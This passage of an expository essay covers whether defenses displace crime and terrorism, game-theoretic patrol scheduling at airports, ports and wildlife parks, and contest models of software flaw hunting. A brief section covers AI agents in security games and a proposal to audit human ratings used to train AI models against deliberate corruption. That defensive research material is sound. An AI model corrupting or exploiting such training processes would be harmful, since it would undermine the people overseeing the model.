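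More studies have not solved these problems. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that met their standards. Five dealt with airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, reports that across those five, the review found an average of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant change in the total. But all five examined the same event, and four relied mainly on the same chronologies of attacks. One counted attacks by month and the others by quarter. Lum and colleagues offer the averages only as an illustration.

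CrimeSolutions nevertheless rates airport screening as "Promising", because it rates screening on preventing hijackings. Preventing hijackings is a reasonable goal for an airline, but a government would also want to know about the other attacks.

### The net effect

If a defense prevents 100 attacks on the protected target but causes 30 elsewhere, it prevents 70 attacks overall. An evaluation of the protected target alone will show 100. Comparing the target with the place that received the 30 extra attacks makes the error larger, because attacks fall by 100 at the target and rise by 30 at the other place, so the defense appears to have prevented 130.

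The new attacks may also be worse than the old ones. If each does r times as much harm, then

net harm prevented = 100 − 30 × r

measured in units of one old attack.

| Harm of a new attack, relative to an old one | Net harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 85 |
| The same | 70 |
| Twice as much | 40 |
| Four times as much | −20 |

The defense does more harm than good once r exceeds 100/30, or about 3.3. For the metal detectors, with 12 fewer hijackings and 5 more hostage-takings a quarter, the threshold is only 2.4. The actual r may well have been higher, because hijackings in those years usually caused few casualties. In an article by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concludes that terrorists who bypassed well-guarded facilities and attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but done more harm to people.

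That judgment depends on hijackings staying relatively harmless. On September 11, 2001, four hijackings killed almost 3,000 people, as many as all transnational terrorist attacks killed from 1988 through 2000. An analyst evaluating the detectors in 2000 would have relied on the harm per hijacking seen up to then, which was far too low for the 2001 attacks.

The number of attacks prevented also depends on whether the count includes neighboring countries. A country that avoids 100 attacks can record all of them as prevented, even if 30 moved to its neighbors. Gaibulloev and Sandler explain that when one country strengthens its defenses, others become more attractive targets and strengthen theirs, until together they spend more than they would if they cooperated. Transnational attacks shifted from North America and Europe toward the Middle East, Africa and Asia after 2001, but researchers have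 to infer the cause from the timing because they lack comparable figures on what each country spent on defense.

### Police at crime hot spots

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. Situational crime prevention makes particular crimes harder or riskier by changing the setting, for instance with better locks, lighting or cameras. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of such projects. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of more than 200 evaluations allowed some check for displacement, and these contained 574 observations. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

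These percentages are only a rough guide. The reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" either effect, which is a weak standard, and each evaluation supplied more than five observations on average, so the 574 observations are not independent tests. The percentages also measure how often displacement occurred, not how large it was. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises police that displacement, where it happens, tends to be smaller than the gain.

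*Hot spots* are the few small places, such as a street corner or a block, where about half of a city's crime occurs. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of extra police attention at such places. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was 0.132 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small.

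Of the 40 tests with usable measurements of nearby crime, 29 (72.5%) leaned toward a fall and 11 (27.5%) toward a rise. If falls and rises were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Only one of the 11 increases, from a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, was statistically significant. The results of an earlier review of 16 studies, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), also leaned toward a fall in nearby crime.

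Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that crime can fall where the police have done nothing new because offenders know the risk has gone up but not how far the increase extends, so they avoid more places than they need to. In the example above, if 10 nearby crimes disappear for this reason and none move, the defense prevents 110 crimes.

In Bogotá, Colombia, however, a large experiment with intensive patrols found that property crime rose on surrounding streets by more than it fell on the patrolled ones. Braga and colleagues point out weaknesses in the study, including experimental streets so close together that patrols on one could affect crime on the next. But that closeness also makes the result harder to dismiss, because the patrols' benefits could also have spread to neighboring streets.

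### A study designed to find displacement

Most evaluations check for displacement as an afterthought. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2005) reports a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that made displacement its main question. A later summary, *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010), describes it as the first such attempt the team knew of.

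Police patrolled two small areas unusually heavily, one with many drug and violent crimes and the other with a lot of prostitution, while researchers tracked crime in the surrounding blocks. This is a demanding test because heavy policing gives offenders a strong reason to leave, and many of them should turn up just outside the boundary. Crime in the surrounding blocks fell, and the improvement relative to the rest of the city was 0.395 standard deviations around the prostitution site and 0.124 around the drug site.

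The study had a third site, chosen for its burglaries, but the researchers dropped it because police were not giving it enough attention. This is unfortunate, because one would expect displacement most with burglary. A burglar can find another house on the next street, while a drug seller needs a corner that customers pass and places to hide the stock, and a new corner may have neither.

### Who moves and who gives up

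What attackers gain and lose by switching methods helps explain why the two bodies of research disagree. In the two-method example, attackers switched only if they gained more from the new method than they lost by changing. In 1969, 96% of American hijackers were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have taken them there.

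Another group of hijackers, beginning in late 1971, demanded a ransom and a parachute. Only one of the 18 who tried this escaped with the money. A modification to the rear doors then made jumping more dangerous, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, before the universal searches began. Someone who wanted money this badly might have turned to another crime, such as bank robbery, but the skills needed to parachute from an airliner would not have helped much.

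Terrorist groups seeking attention or the release of prisoners had better alternatives to hijacking. A kidnapping or an embassy siege could serve the same purpose and needed similar people and weapons. Enders compares such groups to firms that switch to a similar product when the cost of their current one rises. If Enders and Sandler's counts include some people who only wanted to fly to Cuba, the committed terrorists must have switched to other attacks at a higher rate than the average of three or four in ten.

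The same groups also changed tactics when governments fortified embassies. Barricade missions declined but assassinations increased, and according to Gaibulloev and Sandler, the attackers killed diplomats outside the protected compounds. The attackers could use skills they already had, and diplomats had to leave the compounds at some point.

Much street crime is less planned. Braga and colleagues describe the theory that offenders come across opportunities during their daily routines, so a crime needs an offender, a suitable target and no one guarding it. Someone who steals because an unlocked car happens to be there will not necessarily look for another once it is locked, but someone who needs money for drugs every day probably will. The evidence on property crime does not fit a simple rule, however. Property crime moved in Bogotá, but in a Philadelphia experiment with uniformed patrols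 it appeared to fall even in the eight hours after the officers left.

Enders concludes that protecting particular targets does little against terrorism and that governments should go after the money, weapons and recruits that terrorists need for every kind of attack. This would follow if terrorists replaced every attack that a defense prevents. If they replace only four in ten, and the new attacks are no worse than the ones prevented, there are still six fewer attacks for every ten the defense prevents.

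### Too near or too soon

Critics of the policing research argue that studies miss displacement because they cover only the next few blocks, or only a few months. Braga and colleagues partly concede the point about distance. They quote two criminologists, Barr and Pease, who doubted that any study could establish whether crime had been displaced, because displaced crimes can take a different form or spread so thinly that they can't be distinguished from normal variation in crime.

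Displaced burglaries are easier to detect when they move nearby than when they scatter across a city. Suppose 30 burglaries move from a hot spot into surrounding blocks that normally have 200 a year. Chance typically moves a count of 200 by about 14, so an extra 30 would probably be noticed. If the same 30 scatter across a city with 10,000 burglaries a year, where chance typically moves the count by about 100, the increase would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

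Offenders tend to find opportunities in places they already know, so the nearest streets are the obvious place to go. For the critics to be right about hot spots, many offenders would have to skip those streets and go farther away. Some may do so because they aren't sure where the extra policing ends and feel safer in another part of town. A fall in crime on the neighboring blocks is therefore good evidence that crime didn't move there, but weaker evidence that it didn't move across the city.

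Studies of larger areas help somewhat. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* evaluated the New Deal for Communities, a British program that worked on whole neighborhoods, and found virtually no displacement around them and fairly widespread benefits. The review *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* located 43 studies of areas larger than hot spots, but none was a randomized experiment, so the evidence is less rigorous at the distances where displacement would be hardest to see.

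The objection about time is stronger, at least for attackers who learn and plan. Some policing experiments were very short; one in the English West Midlands could use only its first 100 days. According to EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, researchers who ran an experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints in India concluded that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and responded. Unpredictable patrol schedules at airports are meant to reduce this problem. After the metal detectors were installed, the estimated rise in attacks with casualties was 40% larger in the long run than in the first quarter. Terrorists also found ways past the barriers, such as plastic guns, flammable liquids and, at embassies, very large truck bombs.

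Yet following attackers for longer makes it harder to identify why they changed targets. Jenkins (2023), in *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures*, reports that terrorist hijackings had almost disappeared by 2020, while attacks on public surface transportation rose steadily into the 2010s. Some of those attackers may have chosen trains and buses because airports were too well protected. But the groups, their aims and the wars they were fighting also changed in the decades after 1973, and nobody can say how many of the attackers would have hijacked an airplane if airports had been less protected.

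## Randomized patrols at airports and in wildlife parks

Police who cannot guard every road into an airport can make it hard to predict which ones they will guard. In 2007 the airport police in Los Angeles began setting up checkpoints on a random schedule that a computer worked out by solving a game between police and attackers. Air marshals, the US Coast Guard and rangers in wildlife parks later tried similar systems. The designers assumed from the start that attackers would go where there were no guards.

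### Committing to a lottery

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one side commits to a strategy and the other side sees it and responds. In the security version, the defender has a few guards and many targets, and chooses a probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, perhaps by watching the patrols for some weeks, but doesn't know where the guards will be on a given day. The attacker then picks the best target.

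Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, give the standard form. If c_i is the probability that a guard covers target i, an attack there is worth on average

U_a(i) = c_i × (attacker's payoff if guarded) + (1 − c_i) × (attacker's payoff if unguarded)

The defender's expected payoff, U_d(i), has the same form but uses the defender's own payoffs. With k guards, the defender's problem is:

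choose c_1, c_2, … to maximize U_d(t), where t is the target with the highest U_a, each c_i is between 0 and 1, and they add up to at most k

One way to solve this is to find, for each target, the best schedule that would lead attackers to choose it, and then keep the best of these schedules.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets. An attacker gains 10 from the first target or 4 from the second if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. All attacks currently hit the first target.

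| Time the guard spends at the first target | Loss per attack if attackers stay at the first target | Loss per attack once attackers choose the better target |
|---|---|---|
| None (no guard anywhere) | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 71% (10/14) | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 |

A snapshot estimate favors keeping the guard at the first target permanently because losses there drop to zero, but attackers then move to the second target and take 4 each time.

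If the guard is at the first target with probability p, an attack there gains 10 × (1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second gains 4p. Raising p makes the first target less attractive and the second more attractive. The defender's expected loss is lowest when the two gains are equal, which happens at p = 10/14 and gives a loss of 40/14, or about 2.86. The snapshot taken at that point also stays correct in the long run, because attackers gain nothing by switching targets.

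The probability of guarding each target matters as much as the randomness. A guard who picks one of the two targets by coin toss each morning loses 5 per attack, which is worse than always guarding the first target.

The solution to such a game is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. "Strong" refers to how ties are broken, which matters when the two sides value targets differently. Suppose attackers value the second target at 8, perhaps for the publicity, though the defender still loses only 4 if it is attacked. If the guard spends 5/9 of the time at the first target, attackers expect 4.44 from either one. The defender expects to lose 4.44 if they choose the first and 2.22 if they choose the second. A strong equilibrium assumes they choose the second. The defender can bring this about by guarding the first target very slightly more often, which makes the second strictly better for attackers.

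### Schedules for police, air marshals and the Coast Guard

The Los Angeles system was called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, so that one open one day was closed the next. The police began using ARMOR to schedule checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols in November. The dog patrols alone could be deployed in 784 ways across seven terminals, and the police wanted to plan for four types of attacker with different aims and abilities. Officers could override the schedule, but the software warned them if their changes were undoing the randomization.

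In 2009 the air marshals, who ride armed on passenger flights, adopted a system called IRIS. Their schedules were harder to compute because each marshal's flights have to form a round trip. The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in the port of Boston in April 2011. The system groups targets into nine patrol areas and chooses which areas a boat visits and how thoroughly the crew checks each one (An, Shieh and colleagues, *PROTECT*, 2012).

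Much of the evidence for these systems comes from simulation. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a uniform schedule, which gave every deployment the same chance. On Fridays, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams on the uniform schedule scored −1.47. But they scored both schedules using the same game that ARMOR had solved to produce its schedule, so ARMOR could not have scored lower with an equal number of teams. The size of the difference is informative only if the game's payoffs are about right.

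Other evidence comes from expert judgment. According to Perrault and colleagues, the Transportation Security Administration independently evaluated IRIS and found it useful, and the system was still in service in 2020. The Los Angeles police kept ARMOR for ten years after internal reviews. In Boston, a Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved under PROTECT.

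An and colleagues also published counts of Boston patrols before and after the change. Crews had been patrolling much less on one day of the week and much more on another. Under PROTECT, crews no longer had a quiet day and visited the more valuable targets consistently all week. The counts are good evidence that patrols became less predictable, but they can't show whether attacks became less likely.

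Arrests and seizures are harder to interpret. Los Angeles police seized more guns and drugs after they began using ARMOR, but Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. Boston crews began reporting illicit activity in the port, having documented none before, but they had also received better guidance on how to patrol. Both systems were meant to prevent terrorist attacks, which are too rare for counts of them to show whether the systems worked.

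### Fare dodgers

Fare evasion is common enough to count. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of patrols against it on the Blue Line of the Los Angeles Metro over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Pairs of officers followed a game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and a uniformly random one on 10, without knowing which they had. When a delay or an arrest interrupted them, a smartphone gave them a new schedule starting from their current location.

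| Average per 30 minutes | Game schedule | Uniformly random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers caught 63% more people with the game schedule than with the uniformly random one, a statistically significant gain. This was even though they found the random schedule unpromising eight times and picked a better location. They never did this with the game schedule.

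The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that the gain came from checking more people, not from getting better at finding the trains with the most fare dodgers per passenger. Officers checked more people because the game gave more weight to busy trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the most crowded places might have done as well or better for a while. They had no time to test this, and they expected riders to learn such a routine eventually.

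Riders also had little chance to learn the random schedules, because officers patrolled at most two hours a day. The trial therefore showed little about how riders would adapt, although the theory behind it concerns attackers who do. Delle Fave and colleagues proposed a controlled trial lasting about a year to see how riders would respond, but noted that security agencies dislike long experiments.

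### Poachers

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, divides a park into one-kilometer squares and uses past patrol records to predict where rangers will find snares and other signs of poaching. A second part of the system uses game theory to plan patrols. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports field tests of the predictions, in which rangers visited areas they had rarely patrolled before, without knowing how PAWS had rated them. The table gives the number of squares where they found signs of poaching.

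| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Cambodia, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Cambodian results are more convincing than the Ugandan ones because rangers in Cambodia covered about the same distance per square in high-risk and low-risk areas. In the first Ugandan trial, rangers covered about 4 kilometers per square in high-risk areas and 1.3 in low-risk ones. Per kilometer, they found signs of poaching about half as often in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. This comparison slightly understates PAWS's success, since a square counts once however many snares it holds, but some of the apparent success in Uganda may come from rangers searching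 the high-risk squares more thoroughly.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the 200 or 300 they said was usual. Xu and colleagues themselves criticized such comparisons with past averages when reporting an earlier trial, because staffing and other conditions change. Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

Xu and colleagues conclude that rangers can safely spend less time in the low-risk areas. This is sound if poachers avoid those areas because the areas have few animals or are hard to reach, but less so if poachers merely prefer other places. In that case, they could move once rangers concentrate on the high-risk areas, like the attackers who took 4 from the second target. The predictions use the previous season's patrol effort, so PAWS can learn about such moves from later data, but these trials did not measure how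 poachers respond over several seasons.

### Attackers who do not watch the patrols

A common objection is that real attackers may never observe the patrols well enough to know the probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) addresses this by showing that, under a fairly mild condition on how guards can be assigned, the defender's best schedule against an attacker who knows the probabilities is also an equilibrium schedule when neither side sees the other's choice, so the defender can use it without knowing whether anyone is watching.

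The reply is simplest when one side's loss is the other's gain, as in the two-target example. With the guard at the first target 10/14 of the time, the expected loss is 2.86 at either target, whether attackers studied the patrols or guessed. Delle Fave and colleagues rely on the same guarantee to justify testing their schedules on riders who had no time to watch the patrols. However, the guarantee can mean accepting a larger loss than necessary. If attackers never learn the schedule and keep going to the first target, a permanent guard there would reduce the loss to zero.

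### Attackers who reason imperfectly

ARMOR and IRIS assumed attackers who always find the best target, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. People make mistakes, though usually they make small mistakes more often than large ones. A quantal response model expresses this as

chance of attacking target i = e^(λ × U_a(i)) / (the sum of e^(λ × U_a(j)) over all targets j)

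If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the choice settles on the best target.

The defender can take advantage of such mistakes. In the two-target example, suppose λ is 0.2. The best schedule then has the guard at the first target about 87% of the time, which cuts the expected loss from 2.86 to 2.62. But an attacker who calculates perfectly would go to the second target, and the expected loss would rise to 3.48. The defender therefore gains 0.23 if the model of the attacker is right and loses 0.62 if the attacker calculates perfectly.

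Yang and colleagues tested models of this kind on people playing attackers in a web-based game. In a later round of experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, used a version in which attackers add up the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, each with its own weight, instead of calculating expected payoffs. The researchers estimated the weights from past choices. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) notes that the weights describe a population, because there is too little data on each person.

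Schedules based on this model beat schedules designed for attackers who reason perfectly. With enough data, they also beat MATCH, a method that protects the defender against attackers' mistakes without trying to predict them. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with security intelligence experts, who reasoned better than the online recruits. The model's schedules still beat those designed for perfect reasoners, but their lead over MATCH was smaller. The experts were still playing a game, with far less at stake and far less time to plan than a terrorist has.

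PROTECT was the first deployed system to use quantal response. The Coast Guard had no record of attacks from which to estimate λ, so its experts accepted a wide range, from 0.5 to 4. The researchers chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result in simulations across that range. They also found that when crews could not follow the schedule exactly, it held up better than one designed for perfectly rational attackers. Schedules of that kind tend to leave several targets equally attractive, so a clever attacker can exploit a missed patrol at any of them.

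### Attackers who learn, and whose aims are unknown

A poacher who loses snares in one valley may try another next month. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, had the same people attack repeatedly in experiments that lasted several weeks. They built a model called SHARP, in which an attacker's past successes and failures affect the next choice. They found that more data from the early rounds did not necessarily help. If attackers have faced only a narrow range of targets and patrols, there is no data on how they would respond to others. Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasts.

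Repetition also gives the defender a chance to learn. *VCAO* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Balcan and colleagues on defenders who adjust their schedule after each attack. Over T rounds, the defender's total shortfall against the best fixed schedule, chosen with hindsight, grows roughly with the square root of T. The average shortfall per round is therefore about ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. Rangers in Murchison Falls remove more than a thousand snares a year, so they might learn this way, but an airport cannot wait for 100 attacks to improve its schedule.

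The payoffs are also uncertain. Airport safety experts supplied ARMOR's, and risk analysts supplied PROTECT's by estimating deaths and economic damage. Attackers may care about other things. Pita and colleagues tested one kind of uncertainty by varying the mix of two attacker types, while keeping each type's payoffs fixed. The schedule hardly changed as long as each type made up between 10% and 90% of the mix.

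The two-target example shows the danger of misjudging either what attackers value or what the defender stands to lose. If the guard is at the first target 10/14 of the time, the defender's expected loss is 2.86 whatever attackers want. A defender who believes that attackers value the second target at 8 can reduce the time at the first to 5/9 and lose only about 2.22. But if attackers value the second target at 4, they strike the first and the expected loss is 4.44. The 10/14 schedule avoids the risk of misjudging attackers, but it still depends on the defender's estimate of its own losses. If the defender really loses 8 when the second target is attacked unguarded, the expected loss there is 5.71.

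### Computer networks and AI agents

Researchers have since applied these games to computer security, where the targets are machines, connections or pieces of software. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared language models with a program that solves the Stackelberg game exactly. Both had to protect seven example networks on a limited budget, with each network described as a map of the steps an intruder could take. The exact solution had the lowest risk at every budget. But the program used the same numerical scores to find its solution that the test used to measure risk, and the language models were not given those scores. Like the ARMOR simulations, the test shows how far other choices fall short if the game is accurate, but it does not check whether intruders behave as the game assumes.

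*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) trains a language model to predict good random placements for honeypots (decoys meant to attract intruders) as a network changes. The model quickly approximates the solution to a game, so its value depends on how well that game describes the attackers.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI agents that took action. Their software turned an agent's logs into a map of possible attacks, computed an equilibrium for a game in which neither side sees the other's strategy first, and gave the agent a short summary of the result. In 44 runs against a server that had a well-known flaw from 2014 and did not adapt, the agents' success rate rose from 20.0% to 42.9%. They also ran contests in which agents attacked and defended at the same time, so both sides could respond to each other, though only within a match.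 In one contest, a team whose attacking and defending agents shared one map won 55% of its matches against a team whose agents had separate maps, and lost 15%.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games to decide which training data and which uses of an AI model to check most closely. For example, auditors could randomly recheck the human ratings used to train a model, in case someone is corrupting them. Kim and colleagues assume that attackers can see the auditing policy, which they admit is unrealistic but consider a safe basis for design. They have not tested the idea. One of the main obstacles they list is estimating the payoffs, which here are the harms each corrupted rating would do.

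## Software flaws when both sides search harder

The guard in the two-target game had a fixed amount of time to divide between the targets. Software companies and the people who attack their products can also increase their total effort by paying for more people and better tools. Both search for flaws in the code that let an outsider take over a computer or read its data. A company that finds a flaw first can repair it. If an attacker finds one that the company and its users don't know about, security researchers call it a zero day. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear site, used four zero days in Windows.

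In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when both sides increase their search for software flaws by the same proportion, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

### Ten flaws

Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker spends effort A searching for them while the defender spends D. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, until that side has found all N. Each side finds a random sample of the flaws, independent of what the other finds. "The defender" means everyone who wants the flaws repaired, including outside researchers who report them.

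The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, which means N or A, whichever is smaller. The defender misses N − min(N, D), so the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is that number divided by N. Multiplying the two gives the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect:

usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table below shows the result for ten flaws when both sides spend the same amount. The last column is an addition to the model and is based on the assumption that each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort allows.

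| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Usable flaws expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

An analyst can't tell from a snapshot estimate of 0.9 usable flaws whether the number will rise or fall when both sides search harder. The estimate fits an effort by each side of either 1 or 9. At an effort of 1, one more unit by each side raises the number to 1.6. At an effort of 9, one more unit by each side reduces it to zero.

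The last column matters to anyone defending a system that a single flaw can compromise. By that measure, defenders gain almost nothing from extra searching until they are close to finding every flaw. Large programs make this harder. If a program has 1,000 flaws and both sides find 900, the attacker can expect 90 usable ones. If both find 990, the attacker still has about ten. So although the model eventually favors defenders, they may have to search much more before it does.

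### Two measures that change with spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the cost ratio R(D) the *ratio-for-success*. It divides the defender's effort by the smallest attacking effort that achieves a chosen result. If the chosen result is one usable flaw on average, the ten-flaw program gives these values:

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort needed | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
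| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | no effort is enough | none |

By this measure, a defender who spends 5 is worse off than one who spends 1, because each unit of attacking effort offsets 2.5 units of defense instead of 0.9. The extra defense still helps, since the attacker must spend 2 instead of 1.1 to get the same result. But the attacker's spending less than doubles when the defender's rises fivefold.

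Garfinkel and Dafoe's companion measure, *success-from-a-ratio*, is the result when the ratio between the two sides' efforts is fixed. The first table showed it for equal efforts. If the attacker always spends twice as much as the defender, the expected number of usable flaws is 1.8 when the defender spends 1, 5 when the defender spends 5, and 1 when the defender spends 9. The peak is twice as high as with equal efforts but comes at the same level of defender spending.

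### Gaps and saturation

When the attacker and defender both put little effort into searching, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation." When both search much harder, the defender finds virtually all the flaws, an effect they call "defensive saturation." Increasing effort on both sides therefore helps offense first and defense later, a pattern they call "OD-scaling."

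They found the same pattern in a model of armies. An invader can attack a border at ten points, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at any point. The invader needs more than twice the defender's local strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the invader concentrates. With one unit on each side, 0.8 units break through. With two or three on each side, 1.2 units do. With four, 0.8 units do, and with five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the invader can't usefully bring more than one to any of them.

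The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the low end. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, which forced the Germans to spread out along the coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger armies on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible beach comfortably. With much smaller armies, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland.

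Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers one point must be able to stop nearly any attack there, just as repairing a flaw stops attacks that rely on it. Second, the defender must be able to cover every point by spending enough. Third, at some lower level of spending, the attacker must be likely to find a point where the defender is weak. Fourth, success at any one point must be enough for the whole attack to succeed, and the attack must fail otherwise. Missile defense probably lacks the second condition, since interceptors would get in each other's way long before they covered every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might meet it, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

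The conditions also help in assessing new technology. Analysts usually ask whether an invention creates a new form of conflict or changes the rules of an old one. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that it may have the same effect as more spending, a possibility that had received less attention. A tool that lets everyone find flaws twice as fast moves both sides down the first table, and whether that helps the defender depends on where the two sides started.

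### Two standard formulas

Economists usually write contest success functions in other ways. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares the two main families. The ratio form, which Gordon Tullock had used to study lobbying, is

attacker's chance of success = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

and the difference form is

attacker's chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (D − A)))

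where m and k are positive numbers that set how decisive an advantage in effort is. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain, multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the ratio form unchanged, and adding the same amount to both leaves the difference form unchanged. Doubling both efforts therefore does nothing in the ratio form, while in the difference form it helps whichever side was already spending more.

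When the two sides spend equally, both formulas give 50% at every level of spending. Neither can reproduce the rise and fall in the ten-flaw program, so an analyst who assumes either one rules out OD-scaling when spending is equal before looking at any data.

The choice of form also affects how much each side should be expected to spend. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side. In the ratio form with m = 1, each side spends 25 in equilibrium and wins half the time. In the difference form with k = 0.04, both sides can spend nothing in equilibrium and still split the prize evenly. This can't happen in the ratio form, because if one side spends nothing, the other can win everything with a tiny effort. Hirshleifer regarded this as a serious weakness of the ratio form, since rivals do sometimes leave each other alone. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit open battlefields with full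 information, and the difference form to suit contests with hiding places, poor information and tired victors.

### One observation fits them all

Suppose an analyst knows that attackers who spend 2 against a defender's 1 succeed two thirds of the time. The ratio form fits this exactly with m = 1, and the difference form fits it with k = 0.69. The flaw model also fits it with three flaws, if success means that the attacker holds a flaw the defender hasn't found yet.

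| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Ratio form | Difference form | Flaw model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| 6 | 3 | 67% | 89% | 0% |

When both sides double their effort, the attacker's success stays the same under one formula, rises under another and halves under the third. Collecting thousands more attempts at the original effort levels would make the 67% estimate more precise but wouldn't help the analyst choose between the formulas. That choice requires results at several levels of effort, with the ratio between the two sides' efforts held roughly constant.

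*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) compared the two forms using 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, fought by armies of very different sizes. Hwang used a more general formula with an extra parameter, which gives the difference form when the parameter is 0 and approaches the ratio form as it nears 1. The estimate from the battles was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and far from the difference form. The results were about 300,000 times as probable under the best-fitting ratio form as under the best-fitting difference form. Yet the ratio form correctly predicted the winner in 213 battles, only seven more than the difference form. A study with a few dozen battles could easily have failed to show which form fit better.

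Hwang also had records of 188 engagements from the Second World War but could not use them to estimate the difference form, because they gave only the ratio of the two sides' strength. Security data that report only relative budgets would have the same defect. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) used the general formula to study how much countries spend on arms and when they prefer to settle.

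Even with good data on scale, the choice of formula can depend on the unit of effort. Jia and colleagues note that the difference form turns into the ratio form if each side's effort is replaced by its logarithm. An analyst who counts effort in dollars and another who counts it in doublings of the budget could therefore fit the same results with different formulas. The number of soldiers is a natural unit for armies, but it's less clear whether to measure flaw hunting in hours, dollars or computing power, and attackers don't publish any of these figures.

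Results can also influence effort. A company that has just been broken into tends to spend more on security, so heavy spending and frequent attacks can appear together even if the spending works. Jia handled a similar problem in basketball data by dropping games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches then rest their best players. An experiment could avoid much of this problem. Two teams could search separate copies of the same program with equal budgets of 1, then 2, 4 and 8 units, and the organizers could count the flaws that one team found and the other missed.

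### How often two people find the same flaw

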